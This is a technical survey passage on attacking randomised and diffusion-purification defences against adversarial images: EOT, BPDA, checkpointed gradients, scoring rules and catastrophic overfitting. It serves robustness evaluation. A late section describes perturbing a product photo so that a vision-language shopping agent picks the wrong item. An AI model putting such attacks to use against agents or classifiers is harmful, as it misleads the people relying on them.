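### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles, such as a 3D-printed turtle that it labels a rifle. The same method works against randomised defences. Let θ stand for the random choices and $f_\theta$ for the network they produce. The attacker maximises the expected loss, whose gradient is the expected gradient:

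$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x \ell(f_{\theta_j}(x),y).$$

At each step, the attack draws $k$ new values of θ, computes a gradient for each, averages the gradients and takes an ordinary PGD step along the average. If the gradient for one pixel has standard deviation $s$ across draws, the average over $k$ independent draws has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, so halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

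An attack that uses $k$ runs per step computes $k$ gradients per image at each step. With 100 steps and $k = 10$, it computes 1,000 gradients per image, or ten million for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

The number of runs needed varies. In a transfer attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), going from 1 to 5 runs per step helped substantially, while going from 5 to 10 added little and took much longer. For the defence in *DRIFT* (2025), however, going from 5 to 20 runs lowered robust accuracy by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. Going from 10 to 20 removed 6.34 points at 8/255, so 20 runs were probably still too few. An evaluator can keep doubling the number of runs until the accuracy stops falling.

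### When the averaged gradient is wrong

Athalye and colleagues exchange the gradient and the expectation without stating conditions, but the exchange is not always valid. If θ has finitely many values, the expectation is a weighted sum, and the exchange is valid wherever each term has a derivative. For continuous noise, the exchange is valid if the loss has a derivative at $x$ with probability 1 and, near $x$, changes no faster than some rate $C(\theta)$ with a finite average. In both cases, the probabilities must not depend on the image.

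Rounding breaks the condition on the rate of change, because a rounded value jumps. Suppose a defence adds noise, uniform between −½ and ½, to a number and then rounds it to the nearest whole number. The average result is exactly the original number, so its slope is 1. But the slope in each run is zero, so averaging the slopes over any number of runs also gives zero. The attacker therefore has to combine EOT with BPDA.

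If the image affects the probabilities, the gradient gains a second term:

$$\nabla \sum_\theta p_\theta(x)\,\ell_\theta(x) = \sum_\theta p_\theta(x)\,\nabla \ell_\theta(x) + \sum_\theta \ell_\theta(x)\,\nabla p_\theta(x).$$

Averaging the gradients of individual runs estimates only the first sum. This matters for stochastic activation pruning, which is more likely to keep neurons with large activations.

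### Averaging losses, probabilities or logits

The attacker also has to decide what to average, and the best choice depends on how the defence combines its runs. Take a two-class problem, a defence that runs three times, and two candidate adversarial examples:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class in each run | 0.95, 0.95, 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 7.71 | 0.92 |
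| Answer from averaged probabilities | correct | wrong |
| Answer from averaged logits | wrong | wrong |
| Answer by majority vote | correct | wrong |

An attack that maximises the average loss selects candidate 1, because one run with a huge loss outweighs the other two. This is the wrong choice against a defence that averages probabilities or takes a vote.

When the defence averages probabilities, the attacker can do the same and then take the logarithm. The gradient then weights each run by the probability it gives the correct class, which focuses the attack on the runs it has not yet fooled. When the defence averages logits, the attacker can use the margin between the averaged logits. A majority vote has no useful gradient, so the attacker must substitute one of these averages.

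### Scoring the attack

Even for a fixed image, the success of an attack depends on how the evaluator counts it. In the two-network example, raising the pixel by 0.06 fools network A but not network B. The chance that this image counts as an adversarial example is then:

| Scoring rule | Chance of counting as a success |
|---|---|
| One run | 50% |
| Majority vote of 101 runs | 50% |
| Averaged logits, 100 runs | 69% |
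| Averaged logits, 1,000 runs | 96% |
| Wrong 10 times out of 10 | 0.1% |
| Wrong at least once in 10 | 99.9% |

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tested each altered image under 1,000 random transformations and reported that, on average, 96.4% of them produced the chosen wrong class. In their review, Athalye and colleagues also used the ten-out-of-ten rule, which makes the attacker's task harder. Their attack on stochastic activation pruning left 0% accuracy under ordinary scoring and just under 10% under this rule.

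A fair test uses the same decision rule and number of runs as the deployed defence. For defences that average logits, *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that the usual 10 to 30 runs may be too few to declare an attack successful. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) suggests one run for defences with few random choices, about 30 for random cropping, and 500 or more for the most random defences.

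Luck can also make an attack look too strong. Suppose a model misclassifies an unaltered image in 5% of runs. An evaluator who checks the model after each of 100 attack steps, and stops at the first wrong answer, would count the attack as successful more than 99% of the time even if it did nothing. Keeping any successful image found during the attack is good practice with a deterministic model, but if the model is randomised, the evaluator must test that image again with new random choices.

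### Random resizing and padding

One of the defences in the 2018 review enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position and pads it with zeros to 331 × 331. Size and position can combine in 12,528 ways. The designers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier was still 32.8% accurate on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

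EOT estimates the average gradient from a random sample at each step, so it does not need to try every combination. It reduced the accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031, and the model assigned every image to the attacker's chosen class ten times out of ten. Athalye and colleagues conclude that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set. EOT draws new samples at every step to avoid this.

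### Stochastic activation pruning and its erratum

*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) adds randomness to a network that is already trained. For a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the defence makes $r$ random draws, choosing neuron $j$ each time with probability $|h_j|/S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the absolute activations. It sets neurons that it never draws to zero. The probability of keeping neuron $j$ is

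$$q_j = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{|h_j|}{S}\right)^{r},$$

and the defence divides each kept activation by $q_j$, so that the expected activation is still $h_j$.

The designers had tested this only with single gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 runs per step and also had to fix exploding gradients caused by dividing by values of $q_j$ close to zero. They reported 9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031.

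But they had attacked a flawed re-implementation of the defence, as Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported two years later in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Dhillon had co-authored the defence, and Carlini had written the flawed code. The original defence averages its output over many runs, but the re-implementation did not. It therefore needed twice the prescribed number of draws to keep clean accuracy at about 83%, and this made it less random. In a wide layer, a neuron with an average-sized activation has a 63% chance of being kept at the prescribed setting and an 86% chance at the doubled one.

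The 2018 attack no longer worked with 100 runs averaged and the prescribed number of draws. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong class on fewer than half of the images. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network had a 70% success rate against the defence, which suggested that the defence was masking its gradients. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used a form of BPDA that kept the pruning on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

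The extra term in the gradient may explain why averaging failed. The expected activation is $h_j$, which has a slope of 1. If a program differentiates $h_j/q_j$ in each run and averages the results, it leaves out the effect of $h_j$ on the probability of keeping the neuron. Treating $S$ as constant, the average slope is

$$q_j \cdot \frac{d}{dh_j}\!\left(\frac{h_j}{q_j}\right) = 1 - \frac{h_j}{q_j}\frac{dq_j}{dh_j}.$$

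At the prescribed setting, the slope is about 0.42 for a neuron of average size and 0.05 for one a tenth as large. Taking more samples would not correct this. Removing the pruning from the backward pass restores the slope of 1, but this is exact only for a single layer. Dhillon and Carlini do not give this explanation, and they warn that BPDA often makes attacks worse.

### More steps instead of more samples

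EOT is not always necessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated several published attacks with one run per step, changing only the number of steps and their size:

| Defence | Gradients with EOT | Success (%) | Gradients without EOT | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
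| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Detection by adding noise | 4,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

An attack on the resizing and padding defence succeeded with 200 gradients, although the defence's designers had thought such an attack impossible. The pruning result is less informative because Gao and colleagues copied the 2018 review's setting and so probably attacked the weakened version.

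Many small steps can replace averaging because the image hardly changes between steps, so the steps add up to an average. If the sign for a pixel is right in 60% of runs, 100 steps of 0.001 move that pixel 0.02 in the right direction on average, give or take 0.01. This fails when the signs are evenly split, as in the two-network example. Steps proportional to the gradient would still work there, because a step of 4 up and a step of 2 down add up to a move of 2 up.

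Averaging gradients over several runs becomes worthwhile when the defence is more random. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each pixel, using 1,000 gradients per image. An attack that took 100 steps and averaged 10 gradients at each step produced the chosen wrong class on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack that took 1,000 steps with one gradient each.

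If EOT does not beat PGD, that is therefore only weak evidence of robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports this result for its own defence and takes it as a sign that the gradients are reliable. But any defence with little randomness would give the same result, whether or not it was robust.

### Strong randomness and weak attacks

Averaging reduces the noise in a gradient but does not fix a bad differentiable approximation of the defence or a poor loss function. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence from 2019, applies a random sequence of transformations to each image. Its developers attacked it with BPDA, using small neural networks they had trained to imitate the transformations.

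*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255. All the attacks used EOT, but they computed gradients through the transformations differently. Accuracy was 52.3% when the attack used networks trained to imitate the transformations, 36.5% when it used the identity instead, and 25.2% when it used the exact derivative wherever a transformation had one. The imitation networks could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, so they could not reproduce a crop. One bad derivative in a chain of transformations can also spoil the whole gradient.

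Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random defence they could from differentiable transformations. Its accuracy on clean images was 89.0% on Imagenette and 81.1% on CIFAR-10:

| Robust accuracy (%) | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| New attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

The new attack uses a different loss and optimiser, and Sitawarin and colleagues attribute its success to gradients that vary less from run to run. On Imagenette, at least 64 percentage points of the robust accuracy measured under ordinary EOT were spurious, even though every derivative was exact. AutoAttack hardly lowered the accuracy.

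*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposes SAFER, a randomised defence for test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps updating itself on the unlabelled images it receives after deployment. SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each image, discards whichever of the five versions (the original and its copies) agrees least with the others, and combines the predictions for the rest. On a set of art paintings at 8/255, it kept 73.1% accuracy against adversarial examples made with PGD on another model, and 73.3% when they were made with AutoAttack instead.

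Koziak and Guo then attacked SAFER itself with EOT. Accuracy fell to 13–18% with one run per step, depending on the variant of SAFER, and to 6–7% with eight. They compare this with 80–84% under the transfer attack, but that range is close to the accuracy on clean images and hard to reconcile with their own figure of 73.1%. The attacker also had access to the defence itself under EOT, but only to another model under the transfer attack. Most of the drop comes from this difference in access, because averaging more runs lowered accuracy by only about another ten points. Koziak and Guo claim robustness only against transfer attacks, and their results don't support a broader claim.

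### Can randomness make a model more robust?

Randomness can, in principle, make a defence more robust. In the two-network example, network A alone fails when the attacker raises the pixel by more than 0.0125, and network B alone fails when the attacker lowers it by more than 0.025. No change fools both, so if the defence picks one network at random and runs it once, no attack within the budget succeeds more than half the time. Each network alone has no robustness on this image, so the random choice brings a real improvement in robust accuracy, from 0 to 50%.

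But this robustness depends on the attacker having only one attempt. An attacker who can submit the image twice succeeds with probability 75%, and one who can submit it ten times succeeds with probability 99.9%. Defenders often average the logits over many runs to get stable answers, but this also removes the robustness, because raising the pixel by 0.06 then fools the defence almost every time. *Stochastic Security* points out that a classifier defined by its expected logits is deterministic, even if computing them takes random numbers, so any robustness it has must come from the averaged function rather than from unpredictability.

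Gao and colleagues make a broader argument against random preprocessing. A defence that transforms images at random makes the classifier less accurate, so developers train it on transformed images until it ignores the transformations. If it ignored them completely, the defence would do nothing. They illustrate this with two classes of numbers, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with standard deviation 1. The attacker can move a number by 1, and the defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The last column follows from their formulas:

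| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive the attack (%) | Robust accuracy over all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1 | 70.4 | 50 |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0 | 65.8 | 50 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 59.4 | 50 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the noise seems to help until retraining and voting remove the gain. Over all inputs, the noise never helped at this budget. It only made the classifier wrong more often before the attack, which left fewer correct answers for the attack to change. The tie at 50% occurs only at this budget. By the same formulas, the retrained classifier does worse than no defence at smaller budgets and better at larger ones.

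Their experiments show the same trade-off in real networks. With up to six of BaRT's transformations on Imagenette, training the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded almost every time.

Gao and colleagues accept that randomness hinders attackers who know little about the defence or can query it only a few times. They also exempt randomised smoothing, which uses noise to certify individual predictions. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for including it. Combining randomness with adversarial training has so far done little to change this. Sitawarin and colleagues made their random defence considerably more robust by training it on their own attack, but on CIFAR-10 it still did worse than adversarial training alone.

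## Is diffusion purification robust, or only hard to differentiate?

Diffusion purification cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It first adds random noise, which is meant to drown out any adversarial perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into realistic images in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Like its forerunner PixelDefend, DiffPure uses a generative model to pull the input back towards natural images. DiffPure is harder to attack because it makes new random choices at every step, runs a large network about a hundred times, and can exhaust a graphics card's memory when differentiated.

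### Adding noise and removing it

With pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the first stage turns an image $x$ into

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and the diffusion time $t^*$ determines α. DiffPure uses $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, which makes α about 0.90 with the standard noise schedule. The diffusion model then works backwards in steps of $h = 0.001$:

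$$\hat x(t-h) = \hat x(t) + \tfrac{h}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat x(t) + 2\,s_\theta(\hat x(t),t)\big] + \sqrt{h\,\beta(t)}\;w .$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable, $\beta(t)$ is the noise schedule, and $w$ is fresh Gaussian noise. After 100 steps, the classifier labels the result.

If the network's estimates were exact, the process would end at natural images close to the input, and adversarial examples are supposedly not natural images. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) object in *DiffBreak* that an attacker can mislead $s_\theta$ like any other neural network.

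The added noise only partly hides an adversarial perturbation. On the 0 to 1 scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 relative to the image, more than five times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker can change all of them in a coordinated way. Changing each by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.17. The perturbation is therefore about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, so the denoising network can still react to it.

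### Checkpointing

Automatic differentiation normally stores every intermediate value of the forward pass, so memory use grows with the number of denoising steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* lists eleven diffusion purifiers and marks nine of them as prone to running out of memory. Checkpointing avoids this by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them:

1. Run the whole defence forwards, and keep only the image after each step and a way to reproduce the random noise.
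2. Run the classifier on the final image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that image.
3. Rerun the last denoising step from its stored input, this time keeping the network's intermediate values, and use them to pass the gradient back through the step.
4. Discard these values and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches the original image.

The computer holds the intermediate values of only one step at a time, and the reruns add about one forward pass of computation. The gradient is exact as long as each rerun repeats the original computation.

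The attack is still slow. Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds for each attack step on one CIFAR-10 image when averaging 10 runs in parallel, and 53 seconds when averaging 128. They used 256 images per dataset. At 17 seconds per step, 100 steps on each image would take five days on one graphics card, unless the attack stopped early on images the model already misclassified. With 256 images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

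### The published figures from 2022 onwards

Nie and colleagues computed DiffPure's gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing the steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, doubted that attacks designed for adversarially trained models were the most effective against purifiers. They attacked a shortened version of the defence, with perhaps 10 large steps instead of 100 small ones, and tested the resulting images on the full version. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, differentiated the purification process in segments and added a loss at each step to push the intermediate images off course. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, used the full gradient.

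Kassis and colleagues collected these figures and added their own. All are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and each evaluation purified the final adversarial image just once. GDMP, another defence from 2022, uses guidance, which means its denoising steps keep pulling the image back towards the input.

| Evaluation | Gradient | DiffPure, robust accuracy (%) | GDMP, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers | adjoint (DiffPure), purifier ignored (GDMP) | 70.64 | 90.06 |
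| Lee and Kim | shortened process | 48.28 | 24.53 |
| Kang, Song and Li | in segments | 46.88 | – |
| Liu and colleagues | full | 62.11 | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | full, with corrected code | 48.05 | 19.53 |

The earlier attacks typically averaged 10 to 20 runs per step, and they took up to 100 steps. Kassis and colleagues averaged 128 runs per step but took only 10 steps.

For DiffPure, nearly all of the drop had happened by 2023. An attack using the gradient of a shortened process removed 22 points, and using the exact gradient did no better within the margin of error. Liu and colleagues' full gradient did much worse than the shortened-process gradient, which is a good reason to suspect a fault in it. DiffAttack's special loss seems to have contributed little, since an ordinary attack with exact gradients came within 1.2 points of DiffAttack.

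Kang, Song and Li found that purifiers with a moderate diffusion length had the highest robust accuracy. Long ones damaged clean images too much. Short ones did worse, according to Kang et al., because attackers can compute their gradients more easily. If that were the only reason, the robustness gained from a longer process would be spurious. But a longer process also adds more noise, so some of the gain may be real.

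### What was wrong with the gradients

Kassis and colleagues found faults in all the earlier checkpointing code. One is a rounding error that arises when a widely used library for these equations converts the time $t$ to its own number format but the checkpointing code keeps counting in ordinary floating-point numbers. The rerun then calls the denoising network at slightly different times from the original run. On one test image, the error in the gradient exceeded 90% of the gradient's length once $t^*$ reached 0.03, and was 100% at DiffPure's setting of 0.1. Kassis and colleagues interpret 100% as nearly at right angles to the correct direction, but this doesn't follow. Two vectors of equal length also differ by 100% if they are 60 degrees apart, and a gradient that far off would still be of some use. They also say only that several earlier attacks are likely to have used this library.

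A second fault was in the code for *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). The code was meant to use Lee and Kim's shortened process, but it ran the defence forwards with small steps and then differentiated as if the steps had been larger. At the paper's settings, the error was again about as large as the gradient.

Guidance caused the worst gradient errors. In GDMP, the input affects the result both as the starting point of the process and through the guidance at every step, but earlier code differentiated only through the starting point. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating through it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation disables by default. On a test image, leaving the guidance out of the differentiation produced an error at least a hundred times as large as the correct gradient.

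MimicDiffusion, a defence from 2024, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so attack code that ignores guidance when computing gradients finds no gradient with respect to the input. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and reduced this to 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications. The scoring rules differ, but a majority vote should help the defence, so most of the original figure was spurious.

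To test their code, Kassis and colleagues checked that every recomputed image matched the stored one exactly. This check would not detect a missing gradient path through the guidance, and they rely on a derivation for that part.

### One purification, the worst of ten, or a vote

DiffHammer also changed how evaluators score the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that testing with a single purification understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image. They purify the image 10 times at each attack step and count the attack as successful if any of the 10 results is misclassified. They also argue that averaging gradients over all the purifications can leave an attack without a useful direction, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones.

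Kassis and colleagues repeated these tests with corrected gradients and added a majority vote. The figures are robust accuracies for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with up to 100 attack steps and 10 runs averaged per step:

| Attack | Worst of 10, in DiffHammer (%) | Worst of 10, corrected (%) | Majority of 10, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | – | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 39.45 |
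| DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 38.28 |
| Plain attack, full gradient | 36.91 | 17.19 | 39.45 |

Using BPDA and a majority vote would have overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by at least 33 points. The corrected gradients also made every other attack much stronger. However, the two versions of the plain attack differ in more than the gradient, because DiffHammer's used ordinary PGD.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffHammer's selective method has no real advantage, and attribute its lead in the third column to chance. But that lead is 18 images out of 256, which seems large for chance. The worst-of-10 rule favours DiffHammer because the method searches for the few purifications that fail. Under a majority vote, its lead shrinks to 3 images.

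The worst-of-10 accuracy figures are probably lower than the perturbation alone would make them. An attack that runs for 100 steps, with 10 purifications at each, gives the defence 1,000 chances to fail, so some images may count as broken by luck alone. Kassis and colleagues measured clean accuracy with one purification per image, so their results don't show how many unaltered images would be classified correctly all 1,000 times. A majority vote is less affected by luck because half the purifications have to fail at once.

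### Is the remaining robustness real?

The most demanding test within the budget averaged 128 gradients per step and took a vote over 128 purifications. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 47.7% accuracy and GDMP kept 32.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with 16 gradients per step and a vote over 8 purifications, both defences kept 30% to 33%. For comparison, the large adversarially trained network in the earlier table of loss functions kept 65.9% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and it needs only one run per image.

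The remaining robustness of diffusion purification is probably not mainly due to difficulty of differentiation. *ADBM* (2024), which introduced a later purifier, also found the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and attacked it with checkpointed gradients and many purifier runs per attack step. With one type of sampler, robust accuracy stayed between 41% and 42% whether the purifier took 100 denoising steps or only one. A one-step purifier is easy to differentiate, so the 100-step version should have had higher robust accuracy if its depth had been protecting it.

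Randomness is a more plausible explanation. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the random numbers as well as the model, they found that the purifiers could not remove adversarial perturbations. They conclude that purifiers resist attacks mainly because their randomness evades effective attack directions. But this doesn't show that the majority vote over purifications is equally weak, because an attacker may be able to fool each purification with a different perturbation and still find no single perturbation that fools most of them, as with the two-network defence in the previous section.

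Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem that they say refutes the defence's robustness. Its proof shows that the averaged gradient points towards inputs that the whole defence is more likely to get wrong. This is true of any sufficiently smooth random defence, robust or not. The proof also does not establish how far an attacker can get within a given budget, so the evidence against purification comes from the experiments.

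DiffPure's true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 48% under a large vote. Kassis and colleagues note that existing proofs of robustness for diffusion purifiers cover only small L2 changes and need thousands of runs per image. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports stronger checkpointed attacks on several kinds of purifier, so the upper end of DiffPure's range may fall further.

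### Smooth perturbations and newer purifiers

Purification does far worse against a low-frequency attack by Kassis and colleagues, which spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels so that noise is less likely to mask them. Instead of a per-pixel budget, the attack has a limit on LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to a person. Even with majority voting, DiffPure kept at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy was still only 0.8%. These results don't make the 48% at 8/255 spurious, because the budget is different, but they matter to anyone who wants to use the defence.

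Defenders have responded mostly by changing the purifier. Liu and colleagues train the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, so that it learns to remove them instead of relying on randomness. *TARO* (2026) proposes another purifier, which remained "substantially more robust" under the low-frequency attack, while an updated DiffPure scored 0.0%. However, *TARO* averaged only 20 runs per attack step, whereas Kassis and colleagues had used 128. Adversarial examples made on the updated DiffPure also failed against the new purifier, but a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

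Kassis and colleagues suggest that a future defence might keep some of its random process private, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives a reason to doubt that this would help. Its attack generates adversarial examples using a fast purifier that is easy to differentiate, then transfers them to eight other defences, five of them based on diffusion. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without any access to the target purifiers. However, the classifier behind each purifier was the same one the attacker had used, so a real attacker would have a harder task.

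### Purifiers in front of AI agents

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on screenshots given to an AI agent. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, sees a shop page with five products and must pick the one it was asked for. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product, by up to 64/255 per pixel, to make the agent choose it. This change is visible, but people still recognised the products.

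The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, adds more noise in the region that an attention map marks as important. Lin and colleagues ran it on overlapping tiles at full resolution, because shrinking the whole image to the usual 256 × 256 pixels makes small text unreadable. In a separate test with questions about text in photographs, clean accuracy fell by 35.7 points with shrinking and by 4.0 points at full resolution.

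An attacker who didn't know the defence used the most effective of eight perturbations made on the unprotected agent. An attacker who did know it continued from there for 60 steps, with exact gradients through the purifier and two runs averaged per step. Most rows cover 60 pages, so the margins of error are often more than 10 points:

| Defence | Accuracy, defence unknown (%) | Accuracy, defence known (%) |
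|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, 4 steps | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| The same with more noise | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Purifier with one fixed noise level | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| SSNI, which estimates the noise level (20 pages) | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| JPEG compression | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Added noise, no purifier | 39.6 | 12.1 |

Accuracy fell by about 30 points when the attacker knew the defence, both for Divide-and-Conquer with its usual noise and for the purifier with a fixed noise level. The attention map seems to add little, since removing it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the attacker didn't know the defence, which is within the margin of error. The amount of noise mattered more than the attention map.

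The attack had not converged after 60 steps. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues extended it to 180 steps and added a restart, which lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 80.0% for the fixed noise level and from 97.5% to 95.0% for Divide-and-Conquer. These accuracies are far above those in the table, perhaps because the longer run used only one of the two types of perturbation that the table combines. They did not run the longer attack on the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is the least certain of the three figures.

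Lin and colleagues also varied the budget on 10 pages to look for gradient masking. Accuracy with Divide-and-Conquer was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255, so a much larger budget does help the attack. We can't use the grey-image argument to judge whether 30% is too high, because the attacker can alter only the wrong product's photo and the agent can still see the right one.

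## Can training mask gradients without anyone intending it?

Training can mask a network's gradients even if nobody has added a defence that breaks them, such as a purifier or a rounding step. This happened when the undefended ballot readers' gradients underflowed. Adversarial training can mask gradients in another way, because the network learns from images that an attack produces, and its loss on those images can fall because the attack has stopped working.

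### A weak attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training looks for weights $w$ that keep the loss small even at the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \ell(x',y;w)\Big].$$

The attacker's problem, the inner maximisation, is NP-hard to solve exactly, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Training therefore uses the image $a_w(x)$ that a practical attack finds, and minimises the average of $\ell(a_w(x),y;w)$. The attack follows the network's gradient, so changing the weights also changes which image it finds. The loss can fall because the network correctly classifies more of the images within the budget, or because the gradient now leads the attack to a harmless image.

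Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel, and let $s$ be the change as a fraction of the budget, from −1 to 1. Let $g$ be the correct logit minus the rival logit, and compare two networks with

$$g_A(s) = 1 - 0.5s, \qquad g_B(s) = 1 - 0.3s + 2.3s^3 .$$

In both, $g$ falls as $s$ rises from 0, so FGSM goes to $s = 1$.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ on the original image | 1.0 | 1.0 |
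| $g$ where FGSM ends | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Cross-entropy loss there | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Lowest $g$ within the budget | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Cross-entropy loss there | 0.47 | 1.31 |

Network A is robust on this image and network B is not, but training with FGSM favours B because B's loss on the FGSM image is nearly ten times smaller. PGD started from the original image also misses B's error, because it stops near $s = 0.21$. PGD started from a random point reaches the error at $s = -1$ about 40% of the time, so training with it would often find the error and correct it.

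### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM takes far less computation than training with ten-step PGD, but it can fail suddenly. Robustness to PGD builds up for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then vanishes within one, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded it in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, around epoch 23:

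| | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy under FGSM (%) | 43.5 | 86.7 |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment measures how much the gradient's direction changes within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y),\, \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ changes each pixel by a random amount within the budget. If the loss is linear there, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst image. After the collapse, gradients at nearby points were almost at right angles, so a single long step along one of them achieved little.

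A very small network can collapse in the same way. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, one filter turned into an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, and its weights grew much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

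A reasonable attack easily exposes a collapsed network, but one that is slightly too weak can miss the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured up to 86% accuracy under three steps of PGD on a network that ten steps broke. Each step was 2/255, so three steps could move a pixel at most 6/255 from the attack's starting point, while the budget was 8/255.

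### Does training favour the collapse or just fail to prevent it?

Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69–77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the end. Pan concludes that the weights drift towards collapse because the training loss barely changes in that direction.

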